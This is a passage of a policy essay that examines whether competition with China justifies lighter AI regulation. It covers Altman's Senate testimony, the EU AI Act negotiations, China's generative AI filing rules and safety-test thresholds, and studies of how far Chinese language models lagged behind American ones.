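An obvious objection is that these men stood to profit from what they recommended. Scale AI spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying in 2022, and Semafor reported a Forbes estimate that its government contracts to date were worth around $60 million. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Altman's position was less simple. He told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, and Altman (2023) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that a non-profit controlled the company and that binding commitments capped investors' returns. But Microsoft had just agreed to invest billions of dollars in OpenAI, and a chief executive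 can want his company to succeed even if he owns no shares in it.

The objection about self-interest also applied to supporters of regulation. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises Andreessen's warning against letting large AI companies use false claims about risk to form a "government-protected cartel". On his account, Altman's support for licensing served Altman's own interests. Marcus, who wanted a regulatory agency, had raised a similar worry in front of Altman. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, it would refute both Altman's case for licensing and Andreessen's case against it.

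A motive does affect how much weight to give someone's word. If Wang would have warned about Chinese spending whether or not it was high, his warning is no evidence either way, and a listener has to look at the spending. Outsiders can check premise 3 by comparing Chinese and American models, as Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding did in June 2023. The objection is strongest against premise 1, which is harder to check because companies know much more than legislators about what compliance would cost. A company that says a rule would cripple it should have to show how many staff, months or dollars compliance would take.

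Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, had heard many industries tell Congress that they were in favour of rules, "but not those rules". He thought the witnesses in May were more sincere. The negotiations in Brussels later that year were a better test of companies' support for rules, because companies there were responding to a legal text.

### Foundation models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mainly regulated uses of AI, such as hiring. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Parliament then had to agree a final text with the member states, and by late October negotiators were moving towards a tiered system with the strictest duties for the most powerful models.

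On 10 November, representatives of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and the talks stalled. In a joint paper that month, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no penalties at first. The governments argued that the risks lay in how people used AI, not in the technology itself.

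Two young companies had pressed for this position. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, had the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who held a stake in it and warned that the Act could kill the company. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, announced a funding round of about $500 million in November from investors including Bosch and SAP. Both offered European customers an alternative to American suppliers.

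China played a small part in this dispute. Mistral and Aleph Alpha hoped to catch up with OpenAI, Google and other American firms, and the French and German governments mainly feared that Europe would come to depend on those firms. Eric Schmidt had cited competition with China as an argument against the Act, but he was an American commenting from outside Europe.

The clearest reference to China from a European leader came after the negotiators had reached a deal. In Toulouse on 11 December, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He said France was roughly level with Britain, which would have no such rules for foundation models. He added that all of them were far behind the Chinese and the Americans. Macron thus treated China as a leader in AI alongside the United States, but he cited Britain as the country with lighter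 rules.

The European argument differed from the American one in more than the name of the rival:

- **The lead.** Europe had none to lose. In the subtraction used earlier for premise 3, *L* was already negative, so the Act could only widen the gap or make it harder to close.
- **The rival's burden.** The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the European Union, wherever it is based. American and Chinese developers would face the same duties there as Mistral, which weakens premise 2. But a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers, which was the second peril Altman had described to Welch.
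- **The harm.** Depending on an ally's technology is a serious matter for a government, but it is much less alarming than the worldwide authoritarian control that Andreessen predicted.

The negotiators reached their compromise late on 8 December. It requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, although many open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Altman had called this kind of threshold the easiest. The small model Mistral had released in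 September was far below the threshold.

The three governments had wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties, but developers do have binding duties and can use codes of practice to show that they are meeting them. No developer needs a licence to train or release a general-purpose model.

All 27 member states endorsed the text on 2 February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also made a small investment in the company. Some members of the European Parliament complained that a campaign for European independence had helped a large American company. The deal weakened the argument that lighter rules would protect Europe from dependence, but it did not show whether the stricter version would have cost Mistral too much.

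### Altman returns to the Senate

Europe was the cautionary example when Altman next testified, on 8 May 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee had called its hearing "Winning the AI Race", and its chairman, Ted Cruz, said that America had to beat China and asked whether it would adopt Europe's "command and control policies" instead. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes a marked shift in Altman's posture over the two years:

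| Subject | 16 May 2023 | 8 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | A new agency should license the most powerful models | A heavy-handed approval process would be "disastrous" |
| Testing | Models should have to pass tests and independent audits | Outside testing is valuable; industry should work out standards before government adopts them |
| Regulation in general | Government intervention is "critical" | "Some policy is good", preferably one light federal framework |
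| The American lead | America must keep it; no estimate of its size | "Not a huge amount of time" |

The word "disastrous", like the 2023 line about China, needs context. Lima-Strong summarises Altman as rejecting any requirement that developers vet their systems before release. But Cruz had asked about "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" on the European model, and a developer can vet a system without government approval. Cruz also misdescribed the AI Act, which has no such process for general-purpose models. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he knew of nobody on the committee who wanted a prior approval process. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no.

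Altman's position had still changed, because in 2023 he had asked for licensing, which is a form of prior approval. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed its standards institute, NIST, to set AI standards, the other three said yes and Altman said it could be helpful. He told Schatz that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he had learned more about how the world works.

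Altman's main example of the burden of regulation was that OpenAI often had to launch new products later in the European Union. Those delays affected European users, but they do not show that OpenAI was developing its models more slowly. He had a better case against separate rules in each of the 50 states, which could multiply the work of compliance. Marcus had made much the same complaint in 2023 about 190 sets of national rules, but he used it to argue for an international agency, while Altman used it in 2025 to argue for a single "light touch" federal framework.

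A narrower lead could justify the change of position. Senator Eric Schmitt suggested that Chinese language models were perhaps two to six months behind, and Senator Cynthia Lummis put the gap at about six months. A three-month licensing delay that affected only American developers would erase a two-month lead but not a six-month one. Altman gave no figure, and told Cruz that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had alarmed investors earlier that year, was "not a huge deal". Even those most worried about China still thought that America was ahead. A month earlier, Wang (2025), in *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, had asked a House committee for steps to "stay ahead of China".

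In 2025 Altman asked mostly for more electricity, faster permits, chip factories and skilled immigrants, which had little to do with safety rules. If those were the main limits on American AI, licensing a handful of frontier models would have been a minor obstacle.

OpenAI's commercial position had changed too. Altman said more than 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that Altman barely mentioned AI safety at the second hearing, after dozens of mentions in 2023. About half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024, and nearly a fifth of the company now worked in sales. Goldman also acknowledged that the second hearing was about competition from the start. Altman admitted to "talking my book a little bit" when he said America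 had to win with its products.

A shrinking lead over China and OpenAI's growing business would both have given Altman reason to turn against licensing, so his testimony cannot show which mattered more. In 2023 he had cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global rules on AI, but no senator asked him in 2025 whether he would support licensing again if China accepted comparable limits. His answer might have helped to separate the two motives.

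## China's generative AI rules as counter-evidence

When Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, China already had two sets of binding rules on algorithms and AI, and had published a draft of a third. By the end of August, Chinese companies needed official clearance to release a chatbot to the public, while American companies did not. Opponents of the race argument cited this record against premise 2, because developers who must satisfy a censor before launching can't be called unrestrained. The record is accurate, but the rules restrained some activities much more than others.

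### The rules before ChatGPT

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of all three. The first set, on recommendation algorithms, took effect on 1 March 2022. It covers software that chooses which news, videos and products people see online, but does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Matt Sheehan (2024) traces its origins to Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm picked stories for each reader, weakening the Communist Party's control over what people read. Platforms must now let staff intervene in lists of trending topics to match "mainstream value orientations".

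Other clauses resemble EU rules. Users can switch off personalised recommendations, and companies may not use algorithms for unreasonable price discrimination. Workers scheduled by algorithms have a right to rest and fair pay. That protection followed a public outcry caused by a 2020 magazine article about the dangers delivery apps created for couriers.

The same rules created the algorithm registry, a government database in which developers must file details of any algorithm that could sway public opinion, including the datasets they trained it on. They must also assess its *anquan* (安全), a word that means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan reported in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. In early meetings about the filings, CAC officials reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that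 company staff resorted to explaining it with metaphors.

The second set of rules covers "deep synthesis", a term that the technology company Tencent promoted as a milder alternative to "deepfakes". The rules apply to text, images, audio and video that AI generates or alters. Providers must register users under their real names, review prompts and outputs, and label anything that might mislead the public. They must also remind users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice, and may not produce "fake news". The CAC and two ministries signed these rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

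On paper, the deep synthesis rules already covered most chatbots. But they were written with faked videos in mind, and CAC officials decided they needed rules better suited to large language models. They published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. Regulators had meanwhile told Tencent and Ant Group, a payments company, not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms.

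### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC took comments on the draft until 10 May, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. On 10 July, the CAC and six other bodies signed the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August. The table compares the draft with the final text. The draft text comes from the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The final text comes from *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an unofficial translation in AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

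| Subject | Draft of 11 April | Interim Measures of July |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only; organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt |
| Accuracy of outputs | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to make content more accurate and reliable |
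| Training data | Providers can ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take "effective measures" to increase these qualities |
| Security assessment and registry filing | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden outputs | Filter them, and retrain or otherwise fix the model within three months | Stop and remove them promptly, correct the model, and report to the authorities |
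| Users' identity | Real names | A service agreement with registered users |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension or termination of the service, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension of the service; no fine |
| Innovation | The state supports innovation, wide application and international cooperation | Adds "equal emphasis on development and security", shared computing resources and public training data |

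The change to the accuracy requirement mattered most. Large language models sometimes invent facts, and in 2023 nobody knew how to prevent this, so no developer could have complied with the April wording. Under the July wording, a company whose chatbot makes mistakes can still comply if it has taken effective measures to prevent them.

The research exemption may have changed the rules less than the English translation suggests. Huang and colleagues' translation of the draft lists research as a separate activity under the rules, but the Chinese sentence can also mean only research that leads to a public service. The July text removed this ambiguity, so a Chinese laboratory could train a model of any size without filing anything under the Interim Measures, as long as it kept the model from the public.

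Dropping the fine was a small concession, since 100,000 yuan (about $14,500 at the time) would have been trivial for Tencent. Regulators kept the power to suspend a service and could still punish companies under other laws, including a privacy law with fines of up to 5 per cent of annual turnover. The deep synthesis rules also still required real-name registration.

A few clauses became stricter. Providers now had to report illegal content to the authorities, and a new article allowed the CAC to have foreign services blocked if they broke Chinese rules. Providers still had to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and remained legally responsible for what their models produced.

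### What a company had to do before launch

By late 2023, a company that wanted to open a general-purpose chatbot to the Chinese public had to go through roughly these steps:

1. It obtained its training data, and any model it was building on, from lawful sources, and wrote rules for the people labelling the data.
2. It built filters and trained the model to avoid forbidden content, such as calls to overturn the socialist system.
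3. It assessed the model's security and submitted the results through the CAC's local office, along with its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials could then try the chatbot themselves.
4. It filed the algorithm in the algorithm registry.
5. Once the CAC had accepted the application, it opened the service, with labels on generated images and video and a channel for complaints.
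6. After the launch, it had to remove and report illegal content, and explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who asked.

In Chinese law this is a filing (*bei'an*, 备案), which is formally different from a permit, but in practice a company could not launch without completing it. Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, calls it a licensing requirement in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and writes that China was the only country to have one for such services. Zhang is otherwise among the strongest critics of the view that the rules are strict.

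Altman had proposed licensing models based on their capabilities or compute, whereas China requires clearance based on influence over the public. A weak chatbot with millions of users needs clearance in China, while a far more capable model that its developer uses only internally does not.

Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu AI and MiniMax also opened theirs with official approval. Baidu had first presented Ernie Bot on 16 March and limited it to selected users until the August release, so the general public waited five and a half months. The rules did not cause all of that delay, because Baidu was still improving a product that it had introduced with recorded demonstrations. Companies without approval fared worse. Zhang notes that Apple removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its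 Chinese store on official orders shortly before the Interim Measures took effect.

The Interim Measures did not specify how well a chatbot had to perform in a security assessment. On 11 October 2023 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, published a draft standard with numbers:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample or size | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any single source of training data | – | Blacklist the source if more than 5% is illegal or harmful |
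| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 random items | At least 96% acceptable |
| List of blocked keywords | 10,000 keywords | – |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

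The requirement in the last row prevented a developer from passing by training its chatbot to refuse to respond whenever a user mentioned politics. The questions the chatbot should answer had to include some about China's political system, history and culture, so the model had to distinguish permitted discussion from forbidden discussion, which takes more work than blocking a subject altogether.

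The standard also shows how far the regulators had retreated from the April draft. A model could give unacceptable answers to one general test question in ten and still pass. TC260 issued the final version in February 2024 with the main thresholds intact. The thresholds made the rules more predictable for engineers, who could test for a pass rate but not for "socialist values". They also made the burden concrete, since a start-up had to assemble thousands of questions and have people read thousands of samples before it could earn anything from the Chinese public.

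### Sheehan on motives and misreadings

Sheehan's first paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, came out on 10 July 2023, the day Chinese officials signed the Interim Measures. It therefore analysed the April draft, and a note added later describes the final text as "significantly less restrictive".

Sheehan describes Chinese AI policy as passing through a funnel with four layers. An event, such as the success of ChatGPT, creates a problem. President Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue about solutions, and the bureaucracy turns some of their ideas into rules. Proposals often move back and forth between these layers. The protections for couriers and Tencent's success in renaming deepfakes are good evidence that people outside the government had some influence.

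Xi seems to have set only the general direction. State media often credit him with directing policy in other fields but had not done so for the AI rules, and the rules are less uncompromising than policies he is known to have controlled, such as the Covid lockdowns. If ministries and companies were bargaining over the rules, China had its own version of the dispute in Washington and was not the single player with a single aim that the race argument often assumes.

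Sheehan identifies three main motives for China's AI regulation. The first and overriding one is to control information and thereby maintain political stability. The second is to deal with social, ethical and economic harms that also concern people in other countries. The third is to help China become the world leader in AI. Leading the world in AI regulation is a "nice-to-have", well behind these three. Chinese officials would have preferred to learn from the European Union's AI Act, but the EU was too slow.

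He warns against dismissing the rules as meaningless because the party can ignore its own laws. He also warns against using them as a political prop, as Senator Chuck Schumer did when he called China's efforts a "wake up call" for American regulation.

Dismissing the rules because the party can ignore them confuses the party with companies such as Baidu, which have to obey. A company has more reason to obey a regulator that no independent court restrains. The dismissive view is still partly right, because a party that can ignore its rules can also drop them. The rules are good evidence that Beijing was restraining its chatbot companies in 2023, but much weaker evidence that it would continue if restraint began to harm China's interests.

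Opponents of the race argument could also use the rules merely for rhetorical effect. That "even China" regulates AI is a good debating point, but it doesn't show whether the rules slow anyone down or would be worth having in a democracy.

### Faster, but stricter?

China regulated generative AI faster than the United States or the European Union. Its binding rules were in force eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The United States had no comparable federal law, and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn*, a spring 2023 paper, described the American approach as centred much more on investment than on regulation.

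It is harder to say whether China was stricter. Zhang argues that most commentators looked at the long list of duties and missed the leniency behind it. Many of the duties repeat existing law without making it clearer. For example, the Interim Measures require providers to respect intellectual property when they train models, but do not define what counts as infringement. American developers were already facing lawsuits over that question.

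On this account, the measures worked mainly as a signal. By June 2023 youth unemployment was above 20 percent, and after Beijing's crackdown on technology companies, investors had reason to fear a similar one on AI. They took the change from a strict draft to a mild final text as a sign that the officials who wanted growth had won. So did regulators and courts, which follow Beijing's lead when a law is vague.

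Zhang cites China's e-commerce law as a precedent. Its first draft, in 2017, had eight detailed provisions protecting data. Technology companies lobbied against them, and most were gone from later versions. She also points out that the Chinese state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict regulation would hurt its own interests.

She quotes a Chinese legal scholar, Zhang Linghan, as saying that failing to develop AI is the biggest threat to national security, which amounts to a Chinese version of the race argument. Officials in Beijing and senators in Washington were both hearing that rules could make their country lose the race.

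Zhang's argument qualifies the claim that the rules were strict but does not refute it. She accepts that control over information remained strict, and this control is the main burden for a company making chatbots. Her strongest textual evidence is that the July measures require an assessment only of services that can influence public opinion, which she says spared many smaller firms. But the CAC's 2018 rules define that category broadly enough to include chat rooms, short videos and live streams, so a general-purpose chatbot was very unlikely to be exempt. She also based her prediction of lenient enforcement partly on the signal, which she concedes is weaker in the long run because the measures are only interim.

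Discretion can also make a regulator harsher. The deep synthesis rules forbid content that harms "the image of the nation", and according to the Asia Society paper, officials can decide who has broken such a rule and when. In 2018 regulators had Toutiao temporarily removed from app stores because of its content, and in 2020 they stopped Ant Group's flotation, which would have been the largest ever, days before trading began. Leniency that officials can withdraw overnight protects a company less than a clear legal right would, so a company that remembers these cases may censor itself more than the text requires.

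A further objection is that the rules address the wrong danger. Of the 31 risks listed in the 2023 draft standard, 17 concern socialist values or discrimination, and the rest are mostly about commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers. None of the pass rates measures whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The final standard told developers to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but did not say how to test for this. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the earlier Chinese rules as mainly about content, algorithms and data protection. Someone who wanted licensing to prevent a catastrophe therefore could not cite China as a country that already licensed AI for that purpose.

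The rules also don't restrict the state. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public, so they don't cover a military laboratory or a police surveillance system. The recommendation rules forbid companies from setting up fake accounts or manipulating users, but the Chinese government itself uses bots to bury unwelcome subjects, according to the Asia Society paper. This gap matters to anyone who shares Senator Mike Rounds' worry about military AI, but it is not unique to China. The AI Act also exempts military systems, and the licensing proposals that Altman and others made in 2023 were aimed at companies.

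### What this means for premise 2

Eric Schmidt said in 2021 that regulation was not stopping things in China, but by August 2023 this was no longer true of chatbots. Whether that damages the race argument depends on the Western rule under discussion.

In the subtraction used for premise 3, China takes the lead only if *w* − *c* is greater than *L*. For a pause on training, the Chinese rules add almost nothing to *c*, because they exempt research and take effect at launch. Baidu announced a stronger version of its model in June 2023, while the general public was still waiting for the first one. A Chinese laboratory could have spent the whole six-month pause proposed in March training its next model, without asking the CAC for permission. The Interim Measures therefore don't weaken the objection that China would carry on during a pause.

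The comparison is much more favourable to regulation when the proposal is testing or licensing before release, because Chinese companies already faced something similar. If American approval took three months and Chinese approval took two, American companies would lose one month relative to their rivals. The delay would affect only product releases, since they too could keep training models while they waited.

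Premises 1 and 2 are also in tension here, because if requiring approval before launch cripples an AI industry, China was crippling its own, and if it does not, America could adopt a similar requirement without crippling its industry. An opponent of licensing could answer this by showing that the same rule would burden American companies more, which is possible. Chinese officials can hurry an application through or overlook a breach when they want a company to succeed, while an American agency has to follow fixed procedures, and competitors or campaigners can take it to court. But that is a reason to design the agency carefully, much as Altman argued to Senator Peter Welch. The argument also needs evidence about American procedure, which speeches about China did not provide.

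None of this shows that China would copy a Western rule. Beijing regulated chatbots to control information, and it would have done so whatever Congress did. Western governments could therefore count on some Chinese restraint without negotiating for it, but they had no say over its form. Chinese officials loosened the draft on their own in the summer of 2023 because they decided it was too burdensome, and they could do so again.

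### The rules by 2026

Far from abandoning the filing system, the CAC has expanded it:

| Date | Generative AI services filed, in total |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 |
| End of 2024 | 302 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 |

The June figure comes from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the October one from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator cleared 133 services in September and October 2026, or about two a day. Applications that only call a model that has already been filed can register with a local office, which is a simpler procedure. By the end of October, 955 had registered, up from 598 four months earlier. Apps already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

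Numbers this large make it hard to believe that the system blocks Chinese AI companies. They are also evidence against the view that the July 2023 text exempts most services, because services that can influence public opinion must still file, and well over a thousand evidently fit that description. But the announcement gives no figures for rejections, withdrawn applications or waiting times. A company that spent eight months removing sensitive answers counts the same as one that passed in eight weeks, so the total is weak evidence of how strict the officials are.

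Labelling requirements have become more demanding. In March 2025 the CAC and three other bodies issued rules, in force since 1 September 2025, that require AI-generated content to carry both a label users can see or hear and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Social media platforms have to check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. This extends the deep synthesis rules from the companies that generate content to those that spread it. The burden on model developers is light, since a label does not change what a model can do.

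Two newer sets of rules go beyond controlling information. On 20 March 2026, several Chinese regulators issued measures on ethics reviews. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and conduct reviews, and some high-risk work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs a review by outside experts. The duty, as summarised, covers AI "activities" in general, not only services to the public. If regulators apply it to laboratories, it will cover the research that the Interim Measures did not, though an in-house committee is a much weaker check than a regulator.

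The other set covers companion chatbots, meaning services that simulate a human personality in continuing emotional contact with users. The CAC and four other agencies published it on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, according to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that these services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or provoke extreme emotional reactions. A legal blog at the University of Cologne calls the measures the world's first national rules specifically for such services, and says that they treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. By the autumn, one human-like service had newly completed the CAC's filing procedure. These rules fit the second of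 Sheehan's motives better than the first, and they weaken the objection that Chinese regulators care only about political speech. However, they do not address what an attacker could do with a frontier model.

China has not enacted the comprehensive AI law. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft, and Sheehan thought one might appear in late 2023 or 2024. Academics have since written their own drafts, including a Model Artificial Intelligence Law. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) analyse this model law alongside the existing patchwork of laws, technical standards and industry-specific rules in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*. They find that in fields such as self-driving cars, local pilot projects have tended to come before national standards.

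Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no national law devoted to AI as of 4 November 2026. The day before, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, had promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" one. The justice minister had made a similar promise in March. For now, chatbots in China remain subject to interim measures from 2023, which the ministries that issued them can tighten or relax without going to the legislature.

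## How far behind were Chinese models?

Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) disputed premise 3, that China is close enough for a delay to cost the West its lead, in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 2 June 2023. They argued that Chinese large language models lagged behind American ones, relied on American research and chips, and had to satisfy censors. They doubted that regulation would slow American companies much, and thought China was in no position to surge ahead even if it did.

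### The case for a long lead

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Jenny Xiao of Columbia University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University wrote in their essay that China trailed by "years, not months". Their figure for the gap came from Chinese AI researchers they had spoken with, who put their country's language models at least two or three years behind the best American ones. The essay does not give the number of researchers or identify the models those researchers had in mind.

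They gave two examples of Chinese models that had looked better than they were. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-sponsored laboratory, released WuDao 2.0 in the summer of 2021. Forbes was impressed that it had ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) as OpenAI's GPT-3. But extra parameters help little without extra data and compute, and WuDao 2.0 combined a series of models, which inflated the count. Its researchers also phrased some test questions in ways that made its scores look better. The second example was Ernie Bot, which Baidu launched with recorded demonstrations. Users who later got access found that it struggled with simple arithmetic and translation.

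Toner, Xiao and Ding compared Chinese developers to a cyclist in the leaders' slipstream. Much of their progress came from reproducing and adjusting foreign research, so if foreign laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones probably would too. This claim matters to the race argument at least as much as the size of the gap, because it means an American pause would partly pause Chinese development. Most Chinese laboratories also relied on American chips, which they could still legally rent from cloud providers, because Chinese factories could only make chips several generations old.

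Censorship also held Chinese models back. In 2023 nobody could precisely control what a language model said, so keeping a chatbot off forbidden subjects meant making it less useful on permitted ones. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models were not even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. The draft rules threatened to add to this burden. Meanwhile, regulatory scrutiny and an economic slowdown were pushing many Chinese start-ups to base themselves abroad.

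The essay ends with a warning from the Cold War, when American officials made policy on the basis of a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, neither of which existed. The comparison shows that fear of a rival can distort estimates, but not that it had distorted estimates of Chinese AI. It is also imperfect, because the Soviet Union hid its missiles, whereas anyone with access to a chatbot can test it.

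Toner, Xiao and Ding concluded that Washington could regulate from a position of strength and should turn its voluntary frameworks for managing AI risk into enforceable law. They defended guardrails in general, but did not propose a pause or calculate how long the United States could delay without losing its lead.

### The study of 26 models

Six weeks earlier, Ding and Xiao (2023), two of the three authors, had written in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* that the performance of top Chinese models was "not far behind the state of the art". This sounds quite different from the essay, and critics of the essay later quoted the sentence against it.

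Ding and Xiao examined 26 large models that Chinese laboratories had released between 2020 and 2022, picking the most significant by parameter count and training compute. For each they recorded the developers, funding, data, chips, test results, rules on access and any discussion of ethics. They also interviewed researchers at leading laboratories and read Chinese social media. Their main findings were these:

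- Seventeen of the models used chips from the American company Nvidia and three used only Chinese chips. The other six did not identify a manufacturer.
- Some developers had matched the compute behind GPT-3. Inspur's Yuan 1.0, of October 2021, took 4,095 petaflop/s-days against GPT-3's 3,650. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second.)
- Others ran short. Huawei's PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but its team stopped training after 796 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of GPT-3's total. Alibaba planned to train a model called PLUG for 120 days and stopped after 35.
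- Three state-sponsored laboratories funded or built many of the models, a more direct role than Western governments played.
- Twelve of the 26 papers or announcements discussed ethics or governance, including bias, misuse and energy use. Many Western observers had believed that Chinese developers ignored such questions.

The study also found a version of the race argument in China. OpenAI did not offer GPT-3 there, and an expert at the Beijing Academy warned that such restrictions could become a technological blockade. He compared developing large models to an arms race and said the academy had a duty to release its own.

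The "not far behind" claim rests on model size and test scores. Chinese developers had built models larger than GPT-3 within a year of its announcement. Ding and Xiao called parameter counts a rough proxy for performance, and added that DeepMind's Chinchilla model had since shown that more training data may matter as much as more parameters. They also warned readers about WuDao 2.0. On test scores, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on SuperGLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks. But many of the 26 models had scores only from Chinese-language tests, which made them hard to compare with Western models.

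Both kinds of evidence describe the generation of models before ChatGPT. The last model in the sample came out on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, some 50 times the largest figure in Ding and Xiao's table. A laboratory could therefore be close to GPT-3 and far from GPT-4, which largely reconciles the study with the essay. Both estimates are still imprecise, because the study relied partly on parameter counts, which Ding and Xiao later criticised in Foreign Affairs, and the essay relied on conversations.

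### Innovation and diffusion

Ding made this argument to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023. The other witnesses were Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. In his written testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) said claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water". He expected the American lead to last.

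His main reason had little to do with language models. Governments, he argued, pay too much attention to innovation, meaning who makes a breakthrough first, and too little to diffusion. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and such technologies make a country richer only when they spread through the whole economy. The United States became the leading economic power in the late nineteenth century because it was better than its rivals at adopting such technologies widely. China, in Ding's view, had a "diffusion deficit":

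| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average world rank on innovation indicators, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank on diffusion indicators, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| World rank for access to and use of information technology, 2017 | 83rd | 16th |
| Firms using cloud computing, 2018 | Less than half the American rate | Over 85% |
| Universities with a researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |

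Ding produced the first two rows by sorting the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations ranking, into innovation and diffusion. The countries were nearly level on innovation but 20 places apart on diffusion. He granted that China had spread some technologies very quickly, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, but regarded these as exceptions.

The figures are consistent with one another, but all of them predate ChatGPT. The university measure is also poorly suited to Ding's question. He wanted to know how many ordinary engineers a country could train to adapt existing models, and a single conference paper is better evidence of research than of teaching. He also acknowledged that his analysis was less relevant to military power, which was what worried several of the senators.

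If Ding was right about diffusion, licensing a handful of frontier developers would carry less risk than regulating how hospitals, banks and factories may use AI. Licensing would affect who makes the next breakthrough, which he considered less important, while rules on use would affect diffusion directly. Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether a country should aim for the fastest possible diffusion or the best rate. Ding replied that a country could spread an unsafe technology quickly and then suffer a backlash, so sensible rules might slow adoption at first and increase it in the long run. Ossoff agreed that there were risks, but thought participants in the debate had become so preoccupied with them that they might hold back useful applications.

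### LeCun and the senators

LeCun used competition with China to defend open research. He told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that AI would become shared infrastructure, as the internet had (*Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, hearing transcript, 2024). Open software won on the internet because it was safer and easier to adapt. LeCun admitted that openness helps everyone, but thought it helped the United States most, because new ideas spread through American industry faster than through more isolated countries. He asked Congress not to regulate open models out of existence, since sharing the basic technology was the only way he knew to stay ahead, but he did not want it to require open release.

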